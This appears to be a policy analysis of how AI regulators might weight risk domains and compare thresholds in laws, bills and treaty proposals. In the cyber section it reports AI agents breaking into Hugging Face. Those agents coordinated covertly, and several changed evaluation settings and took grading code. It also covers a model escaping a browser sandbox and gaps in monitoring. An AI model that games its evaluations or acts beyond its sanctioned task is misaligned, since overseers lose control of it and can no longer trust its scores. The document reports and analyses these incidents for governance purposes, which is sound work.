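OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a newer version of the test with 20 recent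 flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

A perfect score on ExploitBench cannot show how much stronger the next model is. A breadth score that relied on the benchmark would therefore have stopped measuring progress in cyber offence just when OpenAI became most worried about it. OpenAI relied on experts' judgement as well as test scores. The trigger also brought new safeguards that could interrupt users' long tasks and work unrelated to cybersecurity, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

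### The events that moved cyber offence up the list

Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold in April 2026, but the company held back Claude Mythos Preview that month because of the model's hacking ability. It gave access only to selected organisations, which used the model to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A measure that used weights from Anthropic's published list would have given cyber offence no extra weight when it most affected what the company released.

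How far to raise a weight depends partly on the size of the jump. Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, which implies that an equally strong model would have arrived around November 2026 anyway. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a more dramatic change, in which new models abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Both accounts can be right, because companies were also spending more on the search. Someone who looked only at the number of vulnerabilities found might therefore raise the cyber weight too far.

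The next event came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym acted on their own and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. According to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*, five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

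A high cyber score captures only part of this danger. The agents needed hacking skill, but they also coordinated with one another and ignored the limits of their task. In 2025 OpenAI had moved long-range autonomy to its research list because the threat model was immature, and 15 months later its agents carried out an attack nobody had asked for. The framework already required safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of models rated High in cybersecurity. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring did not cover every training and test run in which models used tools, a gap that giving more weight to cyber offence would not have filled.

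OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, tightened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity. Other companies also had incidents, including Meta, which disclosed in August that a model in development had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured the model's internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

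### Two assessments of AI research

There is much less agreement about whether AI research has reached a dangerous level. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment, using Anthropic's internal data, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

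Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its AI research threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

Google DeepMind had come to a different conclusion about itself in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that the company found no significant speed-up. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview that The News International published on 29 November, the company's Koray Kavukcuoglu called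 AI's role in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

The assessments may disagree partly because one company can automate its research sooner than another, but they also measured different things. METR, an outside evaluator, looked at progress on well-specified tasks, where AI performs best. Google DeepMind assessed itself, using its own general index and how its engineers work.

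The companies' thresholds differ as well. Anthropic's applies if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due largely to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration. It also applies if AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. Google DeepMind's lower threshold requires that AI has already accelerated progress substantially beyond historical rates. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed. A company that had seen no acceleration yet but expected the rate of progress to double within a year could meet Anthropic's threshold but not the other two.

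Anthropic narrowed its definition in July 2026. Under the new definition, the threshold would not be met if progress stayed constant only because AI made up for a slowdown elsewhere. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

These thresholds are hard to translate into a weight because a breadth score needs a test result for each model, while the thresholds mostly concern how fast a whole company is advancing. Anthropic's declaration in November did not depend on any model passing a particular test, so regulators have no new score to use and only a loose reason to raise the weight.

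### One system under three sets of weights

Suppose a regulator follows the companies' lists. It uses the ten domains from earlier, gives each listed domain six times the weight of an unlisted one, and restricts any system with a total of at least 0.50. In 2023 it adopts OpenAI's four categories, treating CBRN as biology and autonomy as AI research. In 2025 it drops persuasion, as OpenAI did.

By late 2026 the lists disagree, so the regulator must use its own judgement. It keeps biology's weight at six times that of an ordinary domain, but doubles the weights of cyber offence and AI research to twelve because of that year's declarations. It gives persuasion a weight of four because only Google DeepMind lists it, and only as exploratory. These weights are illustrative, and another regulator could interpret the same events differently.

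| Domain | System F's score | 2023 weight | 2025 weight | Late 2026 weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Cyber offence | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Persuasion | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| AI research | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Six other domains (average) | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Weighted total | | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The rule restricts System F in 2023, lifts the restriction in 2025 and restricts it again in late 2026, although the system never changes. The first restriction is mainly due to persuasion, and the second is mainly due to hacking and AI research. A developer that responded in 2023 by making the model less persuasive would not have addressed the main reasons for the 2026 restriction.

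Changing one domain's weight also affects systems with little ability in that domain. System G scores 0.10 in persuasion, 0.40 in biology, 0.60 in both cyber offence and AI research, and 0.50 elsewhere. Its total is 0.44 under the 2023 weights and 0.51 under the 2025 weights. Dropping persuasion therefore makes the restriction apply to a system that can barely persuade anyone, because persuasion's share of the total is redistributed to the other domains.

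The regulator could cut the persuasion weight to that of an ordinary domain and leave the other weights unchanged, so that the weights no longer add up to 1. But then a system that scores 0.55 in every domain would see its overall score drop from 0.55 to 0.46 and would no longer be restricted. To prevent that, the regulator would also have to lower the threshold, which would bring back the problem with System G.

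### Triggers need revising too

Domain triggers would not have given System F a stable status either. With triggers at 0.75 in every listed domain, the rule would have covered System F in 2023 because of its persuasion score. It would have been exempt in 2025, when persuasion left the list, and covered again in late 2026 if the regulator restored the trigger. System G never reaches 0.75 in any domain, so these changes would not have affected it.

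Trigger levels go out of date, just as the list of domains does. OpenAI loosened its definition of Critical cyber capability, Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised OpenAI's 2025 thresholds, particularly those for cyber. The companies also measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If legislators wrote any of these details into a statute, someone would have to keep them up to date.

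When the list of feared domains changes, a regulator that has kept each system's domain scores can apply new weights to all of them in minutes, whereas a new or redefined trigger may require new tests. Companies whose systems change status still need time to comply, however, and may contest the new weights.

Frequent revision can also reflect learning. Anthropic relaxed its replication threshold after deciding that the original was too cautious, and Google DeepMind added lower levels to catch smaller risks. Bengio and colleagues updated their research priorities after a year because misuse and the abilities of AI agents had grown, and they gave society's resilience its own section because prevention had proved insufficient. Their priorities also include child safety and users' mental health, which none of the three companies' frameworks treats as a separate domain. A list unchanged since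 2023 would be more predictable, but it would not reflect this evidence.

It matters whether a revision is made because of evidence about harm or for convenience. Outsiders can judge this more easily when a company gives a reason for each change, as OpenAI did for persuasion, even if they find the reason weak. Weights make this harder to judge, because a cut from 0.20 to 0.16 could reflect new evidence, a change in another domain, or lobbying.

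### Rules for updating

The companies have tried several timetables for reviewing which domains they track. In 2023 OpenAI planned monthly reports that could include proposals for new categories, with a fast track for urgent risks. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises only to review the tracked categories periodically or when it learns something significant. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate. It has published a new version every seven to nine months.

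A fixed schedule makes a company reassess its models even when nothing dramatic has happened, but it can encourage rushed work. Anthropic originally had to evaluate its models every three months, and missed one deadline by three days. In 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing, according to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It now publishes risk reports every three to six months, with additional analyses for some models whose risks significantly exceed those it has already assessed.

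An annual review would have worked badly in 2026. If it took place each January, the first High cyber rating, the restriction of Mythos Preview, the Hugging Face break-in, Astra's Critical rating and Anthropic's AI research declaration would all have fallen between two reviews. A July review would have covered the Mythos decision but might have come before the break-in.

Tying reviews to events would help. A rule could require a regulator to reconsider a domain within 30 days of a serious incident or a declared threshold crossing. This would depend on companies reporting events promptly, and one alarming incident could lead to an overreaction. It would also do little for a domain like persuasion, where harm may build up slowly without an event to start a review. Fixed review dates are useful for those domains, so it makes sense to have both.

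A promised revision can also come too late. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached a Critical level. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that Astra might be at that level. On 18 August, OpenAI was still planning the update, and two weeks later it rated Astra Critical under the old framework. It is also unclear how many people were working on such questions. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes the report. A statute could avoid relying on goodwill by naming the body responsible for revisions, funding it, and specifying what happens if it misses a deadline.

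The rules could also treat additions and removals differently. If the regulator is slow to add a dangerous domain, people may come to harm before the rule takes effect, whereas a domain that stays on the list too long mostly burdens developers and users. The regulator could therefore add a domain as a trigger quickly and provisionally, and remove it only after publishing its evidence and inviting objections. This is harder with weights that must add up to 1, because raising one always lowers another.

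If a regulator uses weights anyway, it could limit the swings by lifting a restriction only when a system's total is below the threshold under both the old and the new weights. System F would then have stayed restricted in 2025. System G would still have become restricted that year, so the regulator would also need a transition period for systems that a revision newly restricts.

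## What laws, bills and treaty proposals have chosen

Few governments will face the problem of revising risk weights, because none of the best-known AI rules uses them. Executive Order 14110 in the United States, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 all single out particular dangers, but none of them multiplies a system's scores by risk weights and adds up the results. A less prominent rule could be an exception, though there is indirect evidence against it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that host no leading AI developer, including the EU. Only 22% of the provisions found there are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI, so they are unlikely to score generality.

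Most of the texts instead start from training computation, which a regulator can check before anyone tests the model, but they differ in what they add to it.

### A thousandfold difference for biological data

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, came closest to a risk weight. It required companies to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was lower, at 10^23. Both thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

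In effect, each operation used to train a biological model counted a thousand times as much as one used to train any other model. But the order set a separate threshold for each kind of model, both based on computation rather than test results, and never added the two kinds of operation together. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 operations and uses 1% of them on biological sequences. A weighted sum would multiply that 1% by 1,000, which gives 10^26, and the rest of the training would push the total above the 10^26 threshold. Under the order, the developer had nothing to report, because the model was below 10^26 and had not learned mainly from biological sequences.

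The lower threshold for biology covered models that a single threshold would have missed. The largest version of ESM3, a protein model from EvolutionaryScale, took about 10^24 operations to train, which is ten times the biological threshold but only a hundredth of the general one. Lowering the threshold for biology also left every other model's position unchanged, which changing the weights would not have done.

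The order had several gaps, however:

- It measured the size of the training run, not what the model could do. A developer that left dangerous viruses out of the training data still had to report, and a small tool for predicting how mutations help a virus evade immunity did not.
- Language models learn virology from papers and textbooks, not from sequences, so only the 10^26 line applied to them. A chatbot could give expert laboratory advice and stay below it.
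- A developer could mix in enough other data that biological sequences no longer made up most of the total.
- Cyber offence, persuasion and AI research had no lower line of their own.

A lower threshold based on training data would be harder to set for hacking than for biology. Biological sequences are a recognisable type of data, and some models are trained on little else. Hacking skill comes largely from ordinary code, so a lower threshold for models trained mainly on code would also cover programming assistants.

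### Broad competence or a dangerous ability

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 23 September 2026 that would permanently ban AI systems for either their breadth or their dangerous abilities. The ban would cover any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

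The breadth part of the definition relies on a count of domains but doesn't list them. Its wording also seems to have become narrower in September. Sanders and Casar's summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range of domains". A system that equals people in seven domains out of ten and beats them in the other three would probably meet that definition, but it would not meet the one Stan describes, because it beats people in only three. Neither version specifies whether the comparison is with an average adult or an expert, which could matter even more.

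Without a list of domains, "most" has no fixed meaning either. Suppose the new department tests ten domains and finds a system better than people in four of them, namely coding, mathematics, cyber offence and AI research. Four is not most of ten, so the ban does not apply. If the department instead tests each of those four as two separate tasks and leaves the other six whole, the system is better than people in eight of 14, and the ban applies. Splitting a domain in two has the same effect as doubling its weight, so officials could give some domains more weight without publishing any weights.

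The bill also has something close to domain triggers. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office had earlier given the ability to subvert shutdown commands as an example.

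Reports of the bill give no threshold for these abilities, and without one the precursors cover far too much. Zhang and colleagues found that language models already help novices a great deal with written biosecurity questions. Almost any chatbot can also deceive someone. If the precursors were applied literally, the bill would ban nearly every leading model, and its test of broad competence would hardly matter. The bill may be milder than that. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. In Sanders and Casar's summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as conducting unauthorised cyberattacks, so a developer could fix a model instead of abandoning it.

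The campaign group ControlAI has proposed a similar mixture. Under ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an American regulator would oversee models above certain computation thresholds and "general intelligence benchmarks". Training above 10^25 FLOP would need a licence. Data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second would need another, and so would developers who build applications on a licensed model. The regulator could also prohibit some capabilities in models below all the thresholds:

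- surpassing human intelligence in general tasks;
- escaping a designated environment or gaining unsafe access to outside systems;
- improving or developing other AI systems;
- having capabilities of concern that no robust safety case covers.

The list covers AI research directly and cyber offence in part, but does not mention biology or persuasion. The last item would cover those only if the regulator counts them as capabilities of concern. The brief does not specify the benchmarks or their passing scores.

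The ban on AI improving AI shows why a trigger needs to specify a level of capability. AI already writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind, and some of that code presumably helps build the next model. A strict reading of the ban would prohibit this, while a loose reading might prohibit only a system that runs all of AI research by itself. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have tried to define their own thresholds for AI research with numbers or historical comparisons, although Anthropic found its threshold hard to apply.

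Under ControlAI's application licence, developers would declare the purpose and sector of each application, so a medical assistant and a hacking tool built on the same model could face different conditions. This would put extra scrutiny on dangerous uses without an overall score. But it relies on what developers declare, and it does little about a model that someone has stolen or downloaded.

### Limits on training and research

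A treaty has a further difficulty, because rival governments would have to trust each other's test results. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, avoid capability tests as the main limit. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting the race to superintelligence. Their draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition with these rules for training new models:

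| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring by the coalition |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

Inspectors would check compliance by tracking AI chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A government can count chips in another country much more easily than it can confirm that a virology test score is honest, which is a strong argument for using computation as the measure in a treaty. The argument is much weaker for a domestic law, since a national regulator can run its own tests.

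The limits are strict enough that the treaty would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much computation produces dangerous abilities, and setting it too high could be catastrophic. The draft also restricts research because they expect better algorithms and data to make models trained at 10^24 FLOP more capable over time.

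The draft's computation limits are the same for every domain, so a model trained on viral genomes may use as much computation as one trained on French novels. The draft singles out only AI research, and there it restricts what people may study rather than what a model may be able to do.

The draft would also leave current AI applications in use, so an existing specialised tool could remain available even if it helped with pathogens. This is reasonable for a treaty against superintelligence, but a government that also worries about bioweapons would need another rule.

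### Lists of risks

Other texts list the dangers and set a separate test for breadth. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it must assess four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Code assigns no weights to these risks, and a good result on manipulation can't offset a bad one on weapons.

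But the list applies only to systemic-risk models, which must first count as general-purpose. A model must therefore be both broad and dangerous, whereas Vanschoren's dual trigger, on its most sensible reading, requires only one or the other. The list doesn't cover a model that specializes in virology, because such a model isn't general-purpose.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, works in a similar way. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its definition of a foundation model requires broad training data, generality of output and adaptability to a wide range of tasks. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The statute recognises three routes to such a catastrophe:

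- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

This list omits persuasion, except where it amounts to extortion or theft by deception. It also omits AI research, which would matter only if it led to one of the three routes. These omissions suit a statute about physical and financial catastrophe, but they mean that the law covers only two of the usual four domains.

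A June 2026 discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would adopt a transparency framework similar to SB 53's, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. An older Senate bill had a shorter list of risks, covering only the most advanced models that pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Under that bill, a new federal office would have developed a "take-home test" that developers could use to check for extreme risks before deployment, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* from Sen. Hassan's office.

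The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published a stricter bill, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, on 4 December 2026. The bill would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones. The institute justifies it by citing cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and evasion of human control, nearly the same three concerns as in SB 53. The requirement for testing before use could also cover models that a company runs only internally. That would improve on rules that begin at release, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face had not been released.

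Governments can also act on one domain without any list. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Trump administration used export controls to bar the company from giving foreign nationals access to it. LawAI, a legal research organisation, attributes the decision to concern about cyber capabilities and says it effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. The ban worked like a domain trigger, but with no published level for Anthropic to test against beforehand. A trigger written into law would have given the company a chance to add safeguards or delay the launch.

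### Deaths and dollars

Another way to avoid comparing domains is to set one limit on harm, whatever its source. A draft bill from Anthropic, which news outlets reported in October 2026, sets the limit at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Similarly, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

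An outcome test gives different domains a common unit, which risk weights lack. Fifty deaths count the same whether they come from a virus or from an attack on a hospital's computers, so legislators do not have to decide whether virology matters more than hacking. If scientists learn that a domain is more dangerous than they thought, they can change their estimates without asking legislators to change the limit.

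The limits still contain value judgements. Setting them at $1 billion of damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured implies that one death is as serious as $20 million of damage, and that a serious injury is as serious as a death. Harms outside both categories get no weight. A manipulated election might kill nobody and destroy no property, so persuasion would get no weight, even though AI beats elite debaters. AI research would count only through any disaster it eventually contributed to.

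Limiting the test to a single incident also excludes harm that accumulates. A thousand frauds of $2 million each cost $2 billion, but none comes near the limit. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 and the EU AI Act, which found that neither has a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to count. Neither law requires companies to report near misses either. The break-in at Hugging Face was one of the clearest warnings of 2026, though it killed nobody and presumably did far less than $1 billion of damage.

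A ban that defines AGI by its outcome is hard to enforce, mainly because a regulator needs to act before the harm happens. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* makes this objection to bans that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction. It recommends precise limits on precursors, like those in nuclear treaties, because companies will exploit a vague definition. The objection also applies to the second half of the Sanders–Casar definition, since nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity.

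It applies less strongly to Anthropic's limits, because experts can at least estimate the chance of 50 deaths. But their estimates can vary enormously, as the forecasts of a major human-caused outbreak did. A developer could therefore choose a forecaster who put its model under the limit, even if a regulator could find one who put it over. An outcome limit is more useful for setting capability triggers than for classifying a particular model, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend for risk thresholds in general.

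Emergencies are different because officials have an event to judge, and a broad description of harm lets them respond quickly to something nobody had listed. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill of July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to take emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Its sponsors introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

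### Whether a protein model can be general

The order in which a law tests for breadth and danger can affect whether it covers a model such as ESM3. Given part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, ESM3 fills in the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3's developer should have the duties that come with a systemic-risk model, but concludes that the EU AI Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

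To argue that ESM3 is dangerous, Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could plausibly make four of these easier, including design and weaponisation. Small gains at several steps multiply, as in a cyberattack. However, they describe their ratings as subjective and cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. The open version should also be less useful for designing a virus because viral proteins were removed from its training data.

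The legal argument is over whether ESM3 counts as "general" under the EU AI Act. Even its smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, more than the billion that Recital 98 treats as a sign of significant generality. The model also does several distinct tasks, such as generating new proteins, predicting their structures and suggesting their functions. But Recital 99 gives text, audio, images and video as examples of what a general model handles. The Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate language as a criterion, and they exclude models made specifically for playing chess or for modelling weather or physical systems.

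Annex XIII points the other way again, because it mentions biological sequences as a type of input. Qureshi and colleagues argue that Article 51 could therefore let the Commission designate ESM3 despite its modest training computation. But only a general-purpose model can be designated, so the Commission would first have to depart from its own guidelines. It could do so, because the guidelines are not binding and call for case-by-case assessment, but a company would have good grounds to challenge the decision.

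ESM3 is versatile only within biology, which isn't what most people mean by general. It can't draft a contract, plan a journey or answer a question about history. In a breadth count with ten domains, it could pass in one at most. If versatility within a single field were enough, a weather model that forecasts rain, wind and storm tracks might qualify, and the term would no longer separate tools from systems that can replace people. The reason to regulate ESM3 is that it might help someone make a weapon, and a law can address that risk without calling the model general.

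A risk-weighted breadth score would probably miss ESM3, as it would miss the expert virology system in the earlier examples. A biology trigger could cover ESM3, but only with a suitable test. ESM3 would score zero on the Virology Capabilities Test because it can't read the written questions. A regulator would need different tests for assistants that give advice and for tools that design molecules.

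Model legislation can have a similar gap. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a template for American states, requires a frontier model to be able to perform tasks in at least two domains of human cognitive activity, such as language and planning. The model must also be capable of causing death, serious harm to people or major disruption of infrastructure if it operated "without meaningful human control". The bill exempts any model designed and deployed only for "a single, well-defined task within a constrained operational environment".

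Two domains is a very low threshold, so almost any chatbot would meet the first condition. The exemption makes sense for a program that sorts parcels or inspects welds. ESM3 might not qualify for it, since the model has several uses and anyone can download one version. But the bill would probably still not cover ESM3, because protein design may not count as two domains of cognition, and the harm would come from a person misusing the results, not from ESM3 operating without control. There may have been good reason to focus a liability law on general systems, and the institute's bill of December 2026 names biological weapons directly.

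The next table compares the largest version of ESM3 with a general assistant that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and has no unusual skill in any dangerous domain.

| Rule or proposal | Largest ESM3 | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Must report | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, under the Commission's guidelines | Not covered | Systemic-risk duties |
| SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered |
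| Sanders–Casar bill | Banned if it counts as weapons uplift | Development paused |
| ControlAI | Probably not covered | Needs a training licence |
| Scher and colleagues | New run of this size banned | New run of this size banned |
| Future of Life Institute's liability bill | Probably not covered | Probably covered |

The executive order and the EU AI Act give opposite results for each model. A government that had adopted both rules would have covered both models without having to decide how much weight to give biology relative to other domains. ESM3 exceeds the treaty's limit by only about 7%, and negotiators could exempt biological models.

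The table does not apply to the version of ESM3 that anyone can download. Qureshi and colleagues list that version's training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but the figure appears to belong to the largest version. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter for each token of data. The downloadable version has 1.4 billion parameters, so training it on the 771 billion tokens they report would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The largest version has 98 billion parameters, and a little over two passes through the same data would give the published figure.

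If so, the open version is below every computation threshold in these texts, including the executive order's threshold for biology and the treaty's threshold for monitoring. The largest version is above some of these thresholds, but it is available only through the company's own service, which applies safety filters. A lower threshold could cover the open version, but it would also cover many harmless models. A regulator would have to test what each model can do to tell the harmless ones from the dangerous ones.
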